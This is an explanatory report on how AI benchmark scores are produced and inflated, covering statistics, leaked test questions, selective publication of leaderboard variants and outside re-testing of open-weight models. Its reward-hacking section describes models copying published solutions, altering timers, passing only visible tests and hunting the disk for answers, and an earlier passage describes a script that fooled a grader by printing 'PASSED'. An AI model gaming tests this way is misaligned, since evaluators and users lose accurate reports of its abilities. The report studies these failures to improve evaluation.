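where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A task solved in three of ten runs therefore counts as 92% solved under the one-in-five rule, and as unsolved if all five must succeed. Researchers write these measures as pass@5 and pass^5, which are easy to confuse. The generous one suits work where somebody can recognise a good answer among several, and the strict one suits work that nobody will check.

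Testers must also decide when to stop a model. V2 allows 50 minutes per task and grades whatever the model has written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks and still passed 65 of them. If more time had let it solve the other 13, its score would have risen by 2 points and equalled GPT-6 Astra's. The computer that runs the test can also affect the score. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic found that infrastructure choices changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by several points. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the time, processing power and memory that each task gets.

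### Marking the answers

Marking by a fixed rule is consistent, but the rule can be wrong. The original SWE-Bench Pro software could not insert its hidden tests if a model had correctly updated a certain kind of sample file, so 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed. Dan and colleagues also wrote a script that got full marks from this software without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the computer's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". They now copy the model's edits to a clean machine before running the tests.

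Some work can't be marked by a fixed rule, so people or other models must judge it. These judges can disagree. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it had 286 suspect tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, labelled 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers labelled 249. Repeating a judgement can show that it is consistent, but not that it is correct. *AgentLens* (2026), a coding benchmark that relies partly on a model as judge, scored the same system five times and got an average of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Most of the variation came from fixed checks on whether the system had finished the work, so the judge was fairly consistent.

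The last step is to average the results. In V2, every task counts equally. Some published scores are averages of several benchmarks, in which case a task's weight depends on which benchmark it belongs to. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to three benchmarks with 66, 124 and 132 tasks, so a task in the smallest benchmark can move the index twice as far as a task in the largest.

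### The margin of error

Suppose a model solves 81% of 500 tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance variation. When each task is either passed or failed, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 500) = 0.0175, or 1.75 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so the result is 81% ± 3.4 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

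If a rival model solves 79%, its standard error is 1.82 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.75² + 1.82²), or about 2.5 points. The 2-point lead therefore has a margin of about 5 points either way and may be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. A model that solved every task would get a margin of zero, even though it might fail harder tasks. Dan and colleagues use a variant called the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4%, the interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8%.

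*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the standard formula assumes the tasks are independent random draws from a much larger pool, but often they are not independent. The maths benchmark MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions made up of 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same kind of correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. (*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, links the tripling to asking the same question repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about shared passages.) No version of the formula accounts for mistakes in the tests or a poor scaffold, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the reported one.

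### Why repeated attempts are not new tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each system ten times, and each system's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the difference, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change which token the model chooses. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. The run that continued with "Let me search" then looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the run that continued with "Let me check" searched the whole folder and solved the task.

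Averaging several runs reduces the effect of this kind of luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, given the typical variation they saw, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes nine runs of each system, and detecting 1 point takes 36. But more runs can only show which system is better on these 500 tasks, not whether it is also better on other tasks.

Miller separates the two sources of variation with the formula

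variance of the score = (*V* + *W* / *K*) / *n*

where *V* is how much difficulty varies between tasks, *W* is the average variation between attempts at the same task, and *K* is the number of attempts at each. More attempts shrink only the part with *W*. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Fifty tasks attempted ten times each then give the same precision as 125 tasks attempted once. A company that treats them as 500 results would print a margin only half as wide as it should be.

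### Comparing two models task by task

Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from whether the benchmark happens to have easy or hard tasks. When two models take the same test, they face the same tasks, so some of this uncertainty cancels out. Only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can separate them. If A alone solves *b* tasks and B alone solves *c*, the standard error of the difference is

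SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The same method can compare one model in two scaffolds. On V2's 642 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 97.7% with OpenCode and 96.0% with Pi. If we treat these as separate results, the difference is 1.7 points with a margin of 1.9, so the true difference could be zero. Dan and colleagues compared the results task by task and found 17 tasks that Kimi K3 solved only with OpenCode and 6 that it solved only with Pi. This comparison reduces the margin to 1.5 points, and the difference no longer looks like chance. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these 23 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur about 3% of the time.

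Whether the lead of 81% over 79% is statistically significant therefore depends on how many tasks each model solved that the other did not, and companies seldom publish those figures. If the leader alone solved 15 of the 500 tasks and its rival alone solved 5, the margin of error is 1.7 points, so the 2-point lead passes the usual test. If those counts were 55 and 45, the margin of error would be 3.9 points and the same lead would fail.

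The more models a table compares, the more likely it is that some difference will look significant by chance. Dan and colleagues made nine scaffold comparisons, and nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. After a strict correction for this, the Kimi K3 result would not remain statistically significant, but Inkling's poor result with Pi would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models, which make 15 possible pairs, on 1,497 shared questions. It concludes that claims about their ranking need both task-by-task comparison and a correction for the number of pairs.

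### When a model never succeeds

A score of zero does not prove that a model cannot do something. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*, we get approximately 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. A model that fails all 20 tasks in a hacking test could still have a true success rate of up to about 15%. The rule also applies to failure rates, so a system that makes no mistakes in 300 tries may still make one in every hundred.

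If a model fails all ten attempts at each of the 20 hacking tasks, a tester might use the 200 failures to claim an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%, on its success rate. That limit holds for the model's average success rate on those 20 tasks, but the limit for hacking tasks in general is still about 15%, because repeating a task that the model can't do adds no evidence about whether it can do other tasks.

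### Whether the test measures what its name says

A benchmark score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for how well a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. One way to check construct validity is to compare scores on different tests, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does for AI. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others, and their scores should be less closely related to their scores on tests of other abilities.

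Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for new benchmarks of language models. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read the rest and kept 445. The experts then answered a set of questions about each benchmark. They found that:

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness"
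- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever material was easily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

Benchmark questions taken from existing material can mislead in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

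The percentages are approximate because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, which include many of those in product announcements. Still, disagreement between readers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they are testing, exclude other skills that affect the score, choose representative questions, disclose reused material, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics, study the errors and justify the link to the real world.

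SWE-Bench Pro V2 does well on several of these points, but its repairs make it less realistic. OpenAI notes that programmers often work out what a change should do through long discussions. V2 removes that part of the job by stating every requirement that the tests check. Kimi K3's score of 97.5% is good evidence that it can carry out a clearly specified change to existing code, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a programmer, who has to find out what people want and write code that colleagues are willing to maintain.

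### What a report has to disclose

A reader can make these judgements only if the tester publishes the details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database that attaches the available details to each score and marks what is missing. The database checks whether outsiders could repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. A result counts as repeatable only if its record includes at least the temperature and the maximum reply length. If the model uses tools during the test, the record must also include the scaffold and the test's plan and limits.

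Those fields are a minimum. A fuller record for Kimi K3's score would include the following, all of which Dan and colleagues provide.

| What a reader needs | Kimi K3's 97.5% |
|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | Kimi K3, maximum effort |
| Benchmark version and size | SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks |
| Scaffold | mini-swe-agent 2.4.6 |
| Attempts that count | One per task |
| Limits | 50 minutes per task, no cap on steps or cost |
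| Internet access | Connection to the model only |
| Marking | Hidden tests on a clean machine |
| 95% interval | 96.0% to 98.5% |
| Who ran the test | Scale AI and Reflection AI, which made the benchmark but not the model |

Few published scores come with this much information. Reuel and colleagues' database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 96.5% of its results lack at least one of the minimum fields. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, the researchers had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers supplied none. Some of these gaps may come from the database itself, which collects results automatically and can miss a setting that a company mentions only in a blog post.

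For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare a company's figure with. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They used that threshold for benchmarks of every size, but on a test with 50 tasks, two careful testers of the same model could easily differ by that much by chance.

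## How leaked test questions and selective reporting inflate scores

A benchmark score can be too high even when the tasks are sound and the company discloses its whole test setup. The model may have been trained on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. The company may also have tested many versions of the model and published only the best result. Some models earn points without doing the task. The margin of error reported with a score doesn't account for any of these problems.

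### How questions get into training data

Contamination can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. After researchers publish a benchmark, people copy its questions into code repositories, forums and new datasets, and the software that collects web pages to train the next model picks up the copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that this copying is fast enough to shorten a benchmark's useful life.

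Models built for mathematics are especially exposed to leaked test questions, because their developers seek out mathematical text. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2024), describes a collection of more than a trillion tokens that includes web pages, books, code and exam questions. It also includes problems that an earlier Qwen model wrote using existing problems as a reference. If that earlier model had been exposed to a test question, it could have generated a variation of it that ended up in the newer model's training data.

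Developers try to filter test questions out of training data. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes the rule Alibaba used for an earlier generation of models. Software compares a training passage with a test question and finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. It deletes the passage if that series has at least 13 tokens and makes up at least 60% of the shorter text. For a 40-token question and a longer passage, the threshold is 24 tokens, so a passage that rewords the question and matches only 20 tokens stays in the data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after exact questions are removed, such as fragments of solutions and discussions of them.

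Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model, for passages that teach the solution to a test question in different words. One question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function to "flatten a given nested list structure". The training data contained a function that does the same job, with a different description and different code. The researchers searched all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data, and still found an equivalent for every MBPP question and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. They tested published filters, including ones used by OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of Olmo, on these equivalents, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

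### Memorising an answer and learning a skill

Changing the numbers in a question can expose a memorised answer. If the model still answers correctly, it has learned a method. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that this counts as generalising even if the model has practised on many similar problems.

Spiesberger's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, whose questions were not in the fine-tuning data. On another set of reasoning puzzles, it stayed at about 28%. The team calls this shallow generalisation, because the model got better at MuSR without getting better at related tests. The evidence that nothing carried over is weak, because random guessing would score 24% on the other puzzles, which may have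 been too hard for the model. Fine-tuning on reworded questions from MBPP, a programming benchmark, also raised the score on a second programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program.

In a trial meant to be more realistic, researchers mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions with 9,500 ordinary training examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. The 5% share of reworded test questions is still high. The researchers based it on how often equivalents of MBPP questions occur in Olmo's data, where they found no equivalents of MuSR questions. MBPP consists of beginners' programming exercises, which are probably far more common on the web than most test questions.

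### Three checks for contamination

| Check | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for test questions | The data, which only fully open models provide | A search for matching text misses reworded copies |
| Show the model part of a test question and see whether it completes the rest | A way to make the model continue raw text, which downloadable weights provide | A model can benefit from a question without being able to recite it |
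| Compare scores on old questions and on ones written after training | Any access, even a chat app with web search turned off | The new questions may be harder or easier |

Searching the training data gives the strongest evidence of leaked test questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the material used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it only because the team had published its data, so the finding is no reason to think Olmo is more contaminated than models whose data is secret.

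Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions requires the least from the developer. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) groups problems by month and reports open models' accuracy for each month. A sharp drop after a model's training data ends suggests that the model was trained on some of the earlier problems, though the tester has to check that the later problems aren't harder.

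### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 test

Asking the cut-off question exposed contamination in Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most widely studied open-weight families. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported a puzzling result in *Spurious Rewards*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often did nothing for other families, such as Meta's Llama.

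Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized test answers. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only those words, a Qwen2.5 model completed the question exactly as published (it asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power) and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 produced a different question. Wu's team then gave the models the first 60% of every problem in several tests and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

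| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, Qwen scored 2.0%. Reworded copies can't explain this, because a model can hardly recite wording that wasn't in its training data. Yang and colleagues had filtered their data against MATH, the larger benchmark that MATH-500 is drawn from, so exact copies almost certainly got past the filter.

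Wu's team generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them to see whether leaked answers also explained the gains from random rewards. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. But Qwen did better than Llama on the new problems, so it had real mathematical ability as well as memorised answers.

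Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Alibaba's research arm DAMO, replied in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They do not dispute the leak, but they report that random rewards also helped Llama and another model, QwQ, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is less independent than it sounds, because QwQ is itself a Qwen model and they tested mainly on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues have better evidence, from an older Olmo model and computer-generated problems. In one experiment with random rewards, the model's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%.

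This dispute is about why random rewards work. Whatever the explanation, Qwen2.5 could recite half of MATH-500, so its score on that test is weak evidence of how it would do on new problems.

### How the best of many tries raises a score

Mao's team reached 80% in the best of 16 training runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The team published both figures. A company that published only the best result would give a very different impression without stating anything false.

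Luck alone can produce this effect. Suppose a company enters several copies of one model on a leaderboard. Each copy has a true score of 1200, and chance moves the measured scores with a standard error of 11 points. If the company enters two copies and publishes the higher score, that score will on average be 11/√π, or about 6 points, too high. For *N* copies, the average is

published score = true score + *c*(*N*) × standard error

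where *c*(*N*) is how far the highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve lies above the middle, on average, in standard errors.

| Copies tested | *c*(*N*) | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1217 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1222 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1225 |

The copies are identical, so none of the increase reflects greater ability. In practice, a company tests variants that differ, so the highest scorer's lead comes partly from ability. If the true differences between variants are as large as the chance variation, the highest scorer of 27 will be about 31 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect greater ability.

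### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena in early 2025, before releasing Llama 4. On this site, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

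Singh's team collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had made the unnamed models. Google had 10 private variants, and Meta's total rose to 43 when the team included a separate leaderboard for images. The team found no private variants from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Several team members disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

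The researchers also tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But the reply does not address the criticism that a company allowed to choose between noisy scores will choose the higher one.

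The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about its simulated gain, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the advantage depends heavily on how many votes each variant gets before the company chooses one. Arena added that votes cast after a model's release gradually reduce the part of its score that came from luck.

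Another disagreement is over which models count as "open". Arena accused its critics of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. In the paper, fully open models received 8.9% of the leaderboard's data and open-weight models received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

On fairness, Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, any developer could submit variants, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It also promised that if a developer tests more than 10 variants at once, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

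### The Llama 4 that voters saw

Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the variant was made to please voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model ranked second on the leaderboard, and Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison first assumed this was the model people could download, then added a correction after rereading the announcement.

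The operator published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operator said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not forbid customised models and that the name Meta used included the word "Experimental".

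Because Meta had published the weights of the standard version, the operator could add that version to the leaderboard without relying on Meta to supply it. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were months old by then. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post that put it in 32nd place. Other testers could run the released weights on tasks where a likeable style doesn't affect the score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of the 101 tracked at the time of its release. The model was respectable, but not the second best in the world. Testers could not use the public weights to find out what Meta had changed in the experimental version, because those weights were from the standard version.

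### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also raise its own score by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. The model that copied published solutions from GitHub during SWE-Bench Pro did this. Other models have altered the timer that measures a program's speed or written code that passes only the visible tests. Reinforcement learning can encourage reward hacking because it strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, including shortcuts the developer overlooked.

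In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers gave models a command line and files to work with, recalculated the correct results where the models couldn't access them, and searched the logs for six kinds of exploit. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained more heavily with reinforcement learning, used one in 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). Both models have open weights, so others can repeat the comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing, treats the comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models. The rates count attempts at a shortcut and don't measure how many points a model gained by it.

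Removing access to the solutions does not stop models from looking for them. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models on 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux, after cutting off the internet and deleting every later version of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the finished solution, mostly on the hardest tasks. Typically, a model first tried to solve the task itself, then searched the project's history, its raw storage, and finally the rest of the disk.

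Some of those searches may have been innocent. Gui puts looking through installed software in the most serious category, but one of the tasks was to fix a package's dependencies and another concerned a library that would not link. A programmer would look at the installed software for both. The searches also could not have raised a score, because there was nothing to find. On a test with weaker protection, they might have raised one, and a reader would not know unless somebody had checked the logs.

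### Tests that keep their questions secret

A held-out test guards against leaks because its organisers keep the questions from the public and from developers. Web crawlers can't collect questions that nobody has posted, so a model can't recite them. This is a strong reason to prefer a held-out score to a score on MATH-500, which is old and widely copied.

Test questions are harder to keep secret with a closed model, because the organisers have to send them to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies hosting their own models for Chatbot Arena receive every question users put to those models. A contract can forbid a company to keep or train on test questions, but outsiders cannot check that it complies. Organisers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they don't have to send the questions to anyone.

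Even if test questions never leak, scores may be inflated when developers know what kind of question to expect. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the benchmark raised accuracy on the unseen half by about 20 points. A developer could similarly train on the public half of a test to raise its score on the secret half. Even on a fully secret test, a company can try many variants of a model and publish only the best score, unless the organisers limit attempts or publish every result.

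The main argument against held-out tests is that readers can't check their quality. OpenAI could estimate that 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and others could repair them, because they could read the tasks. If a held-out test had the same faults, its scores would look just as precise, and only the organisers could find them. The organisers may also have reasons not to look, for instance if a developer pays for the test.

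A held-out score is therefore good evidence that a model did not memorise the answers, but weaker evidence that the test measures the ability it is named for. The score is more trustworthy if the organisers are independent of the companies they test and publish sample questions, the number of tasks and the full test setup. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually replacing a benchmark's questions. Organisers can then publish the old ones so readers can check whether they were sound, though only after the scores have appeared.

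## How outsiders re-test a model whose weights are public

Readers of a test score have to trust whoever produced it, whether that is the company that made the model or the organisers of a held-out test. When the weights are public, someone who trusts neither can download the model and repeat the test. Outsiders have found some claims exaggerated this way and confirmed others. They have also underrated good models by running them incorrectly.

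### Three obstacles with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues sort the difficulties of testing a closed model into three problems. One is the versioning problem: the company may change or withdraw a model after outsiders have tested it. To solve this, a company would have to let customers choose an exact version, keep that version available for a reasonable time and give outsiders reason to believe it had done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does all of this.

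A company's published scores can change too. In September 2026, OpenAI published its launch post for Astra, took it down and republished it with different figures that seemed to favour the model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said the withdrawal was unrelated to the figures. Outsiders can test whatever version of Astra OpenAI is selling, but they cannot confirm that it is the version that produced either set of scores.

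Outsiders can't separate a closed model from the product around it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven chat systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families with the matching models in their makers' programming interfaces (APIs), and found that API scores don't reliably carry over to the chat products. Companies don't generally reveal which version of a model writes each chat reply, so the researchers had to pair each product with the closest model they could find in the documentation. Some of the differences they measured may therefore be between two different models.

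The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns little besides text. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model grasps what is physically possible, using a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unusual but possible ending and "water" is impossible, so the researcher checks which word the model assigns a higher probability. A closed model's output won't show this, because neither word is likely to be its top choice. The researcher could ask the model which ending makes more sense, but that tests whether it can answer questions about sentences, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

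Anyone who keeps a copy of a model's weights and runs it without the product can re-test the same version and know that the results come from the model rather than the software around it. They can also see all the model's probabilities and internal states, though some questions about why it behaves as it does still require the training data. Michaelov and colleagues summarise which kind of model is sufficient for which research aim.

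| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that something can be done | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that somebody can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if testers can also separate model from product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
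| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, as it may take training data or code |

The first two rows are an important concession to closed models. A correct mathematical proof produced by a closed model remains correct after the company withdraws the model, and it shows that an AI system could find the proof. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend closed products for research on how AI affects its users, since those are the systems people use.

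They advise readers to be sceptical of any comparison between closed models, though the advice matters less to a customer who is only choosing between two subscriptions.

### How to repeat a test

Anyone repeating a test should first record exactly which files and software they are using. Hugging Face gives each revision of a model's files its own identifier. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lists both the revision and the version of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. The revision mattered because Moonshot AI later corrected the files that format the model's prompts, after which tests under the same model name gave very different results. Michaelov and colleagues add that testers should note when and where they downloaded the files and, if the licence allows, keep a copy they can share. These steps require disk space and care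 but no special skill.

The tester next chooses a precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. The safest choice is the precision at which the developer published the weights. If a more compressed copy scores low, the tester can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or the compression lowered the score. Precision also determines the hardware cost. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted at the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that the model fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB of memory, but Mavrin (2026) objects in *In harmony with gpt-oss* that a long coding session needs much more. Someone comfortable with a command line can rent a chip and run a model of this size.

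Getting the prompt format and settings right takes the most skill. A chat model needs particular markers in its input to show who is speaking, and software that gets them wrong can ruin the model's performance without producing an error message. The engineer testing Kimi K2 sent it 4,000 requests, many of which should have led to a tool call, which is structured text that other software uses to run a search or a program. Moonshot AI's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but the engineer's first attempt produced only 218.

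There were three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a form that Kimi's formatting file couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
- vLLM discarded some tool calls because their labels departed slightly from the official format.

The engineer and Moonshot AI raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007), mainly by fixing the first two problems. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that Kimi K2 could barely use tools. The fixes required an engineer who could read vLLM's code and had Moonshot AI's help.

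Wrong sampling settings can also distort scores. Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that misused settings such as temperature caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. It now forces its own service to use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that small changes in the test setup could greatly change the scores of popular open reasoning models.

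Before testing anything new, the tester should try to reproduce a score that the developer has published along with the settings used. For Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI gives the temperature, top-p, maximum reply length and expected score on three benchmarks. One of them, which tests reading text in images, takes five minutes. Another is the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, on which the model averaged 98.4% over 32 attempts. A tester who gets 80% should look for a mistake in the setup before disputing the published score. Moonshot AI's full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours, which would cost $480 if each chip rented for $2 an hour.

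Matching one score doesn't rule out every mistake. Moonshot AI also measures how often another installation of Kimi decides to call a tool in the same cases as its own service. The measure is

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the installation's tool calls that Moonshot AI's service also made, and *R* is the share of the service's tool calls that the installation also made. After the repairs, the engineer's *P* was 82.0% and *R* was 85.2%, which gives 83.6%. Moonshot AI's service averages 84% when compared with itself, because sampling makes each run different. By this measure the installation was as good as the original. Yet 24% of its tool calls were invalid, and the original made no invalid ones. A tester should therefore reproduce a score on the same kind of task as the new test.

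New results don't mean much until this is done. The tester can then use questions written after the model's release, tasks from a particular job, or a language that the developer ignored. Designing good questions depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing computers, so a nurse or a translator may write them better than an engineer.

### The cheaper route through a hosting company

Companies that host open-weight models will run them for anyone who pays per token, so testers don't need their own hardware and can skip most of the installation work. In August 2025, the median price for gpt-oss-120b was $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. At those prices, a test of 500 short questions costs about $3.50 if the model writes 10,000 tokens on each, including its reasoning. Tasks with many steps cost more. Artificial Analysis'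 *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts, the cheapest of which charges about 7 cents per task on the site's benchmark index.

The tester still needs to write or adapt a short program. Some hosts also supply token probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues point to publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open models without owning the hardware.

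A hosting company can change a model's precision, the software that runs it or even its weights without telling the customer, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that hosting companies solve the versioning problem.

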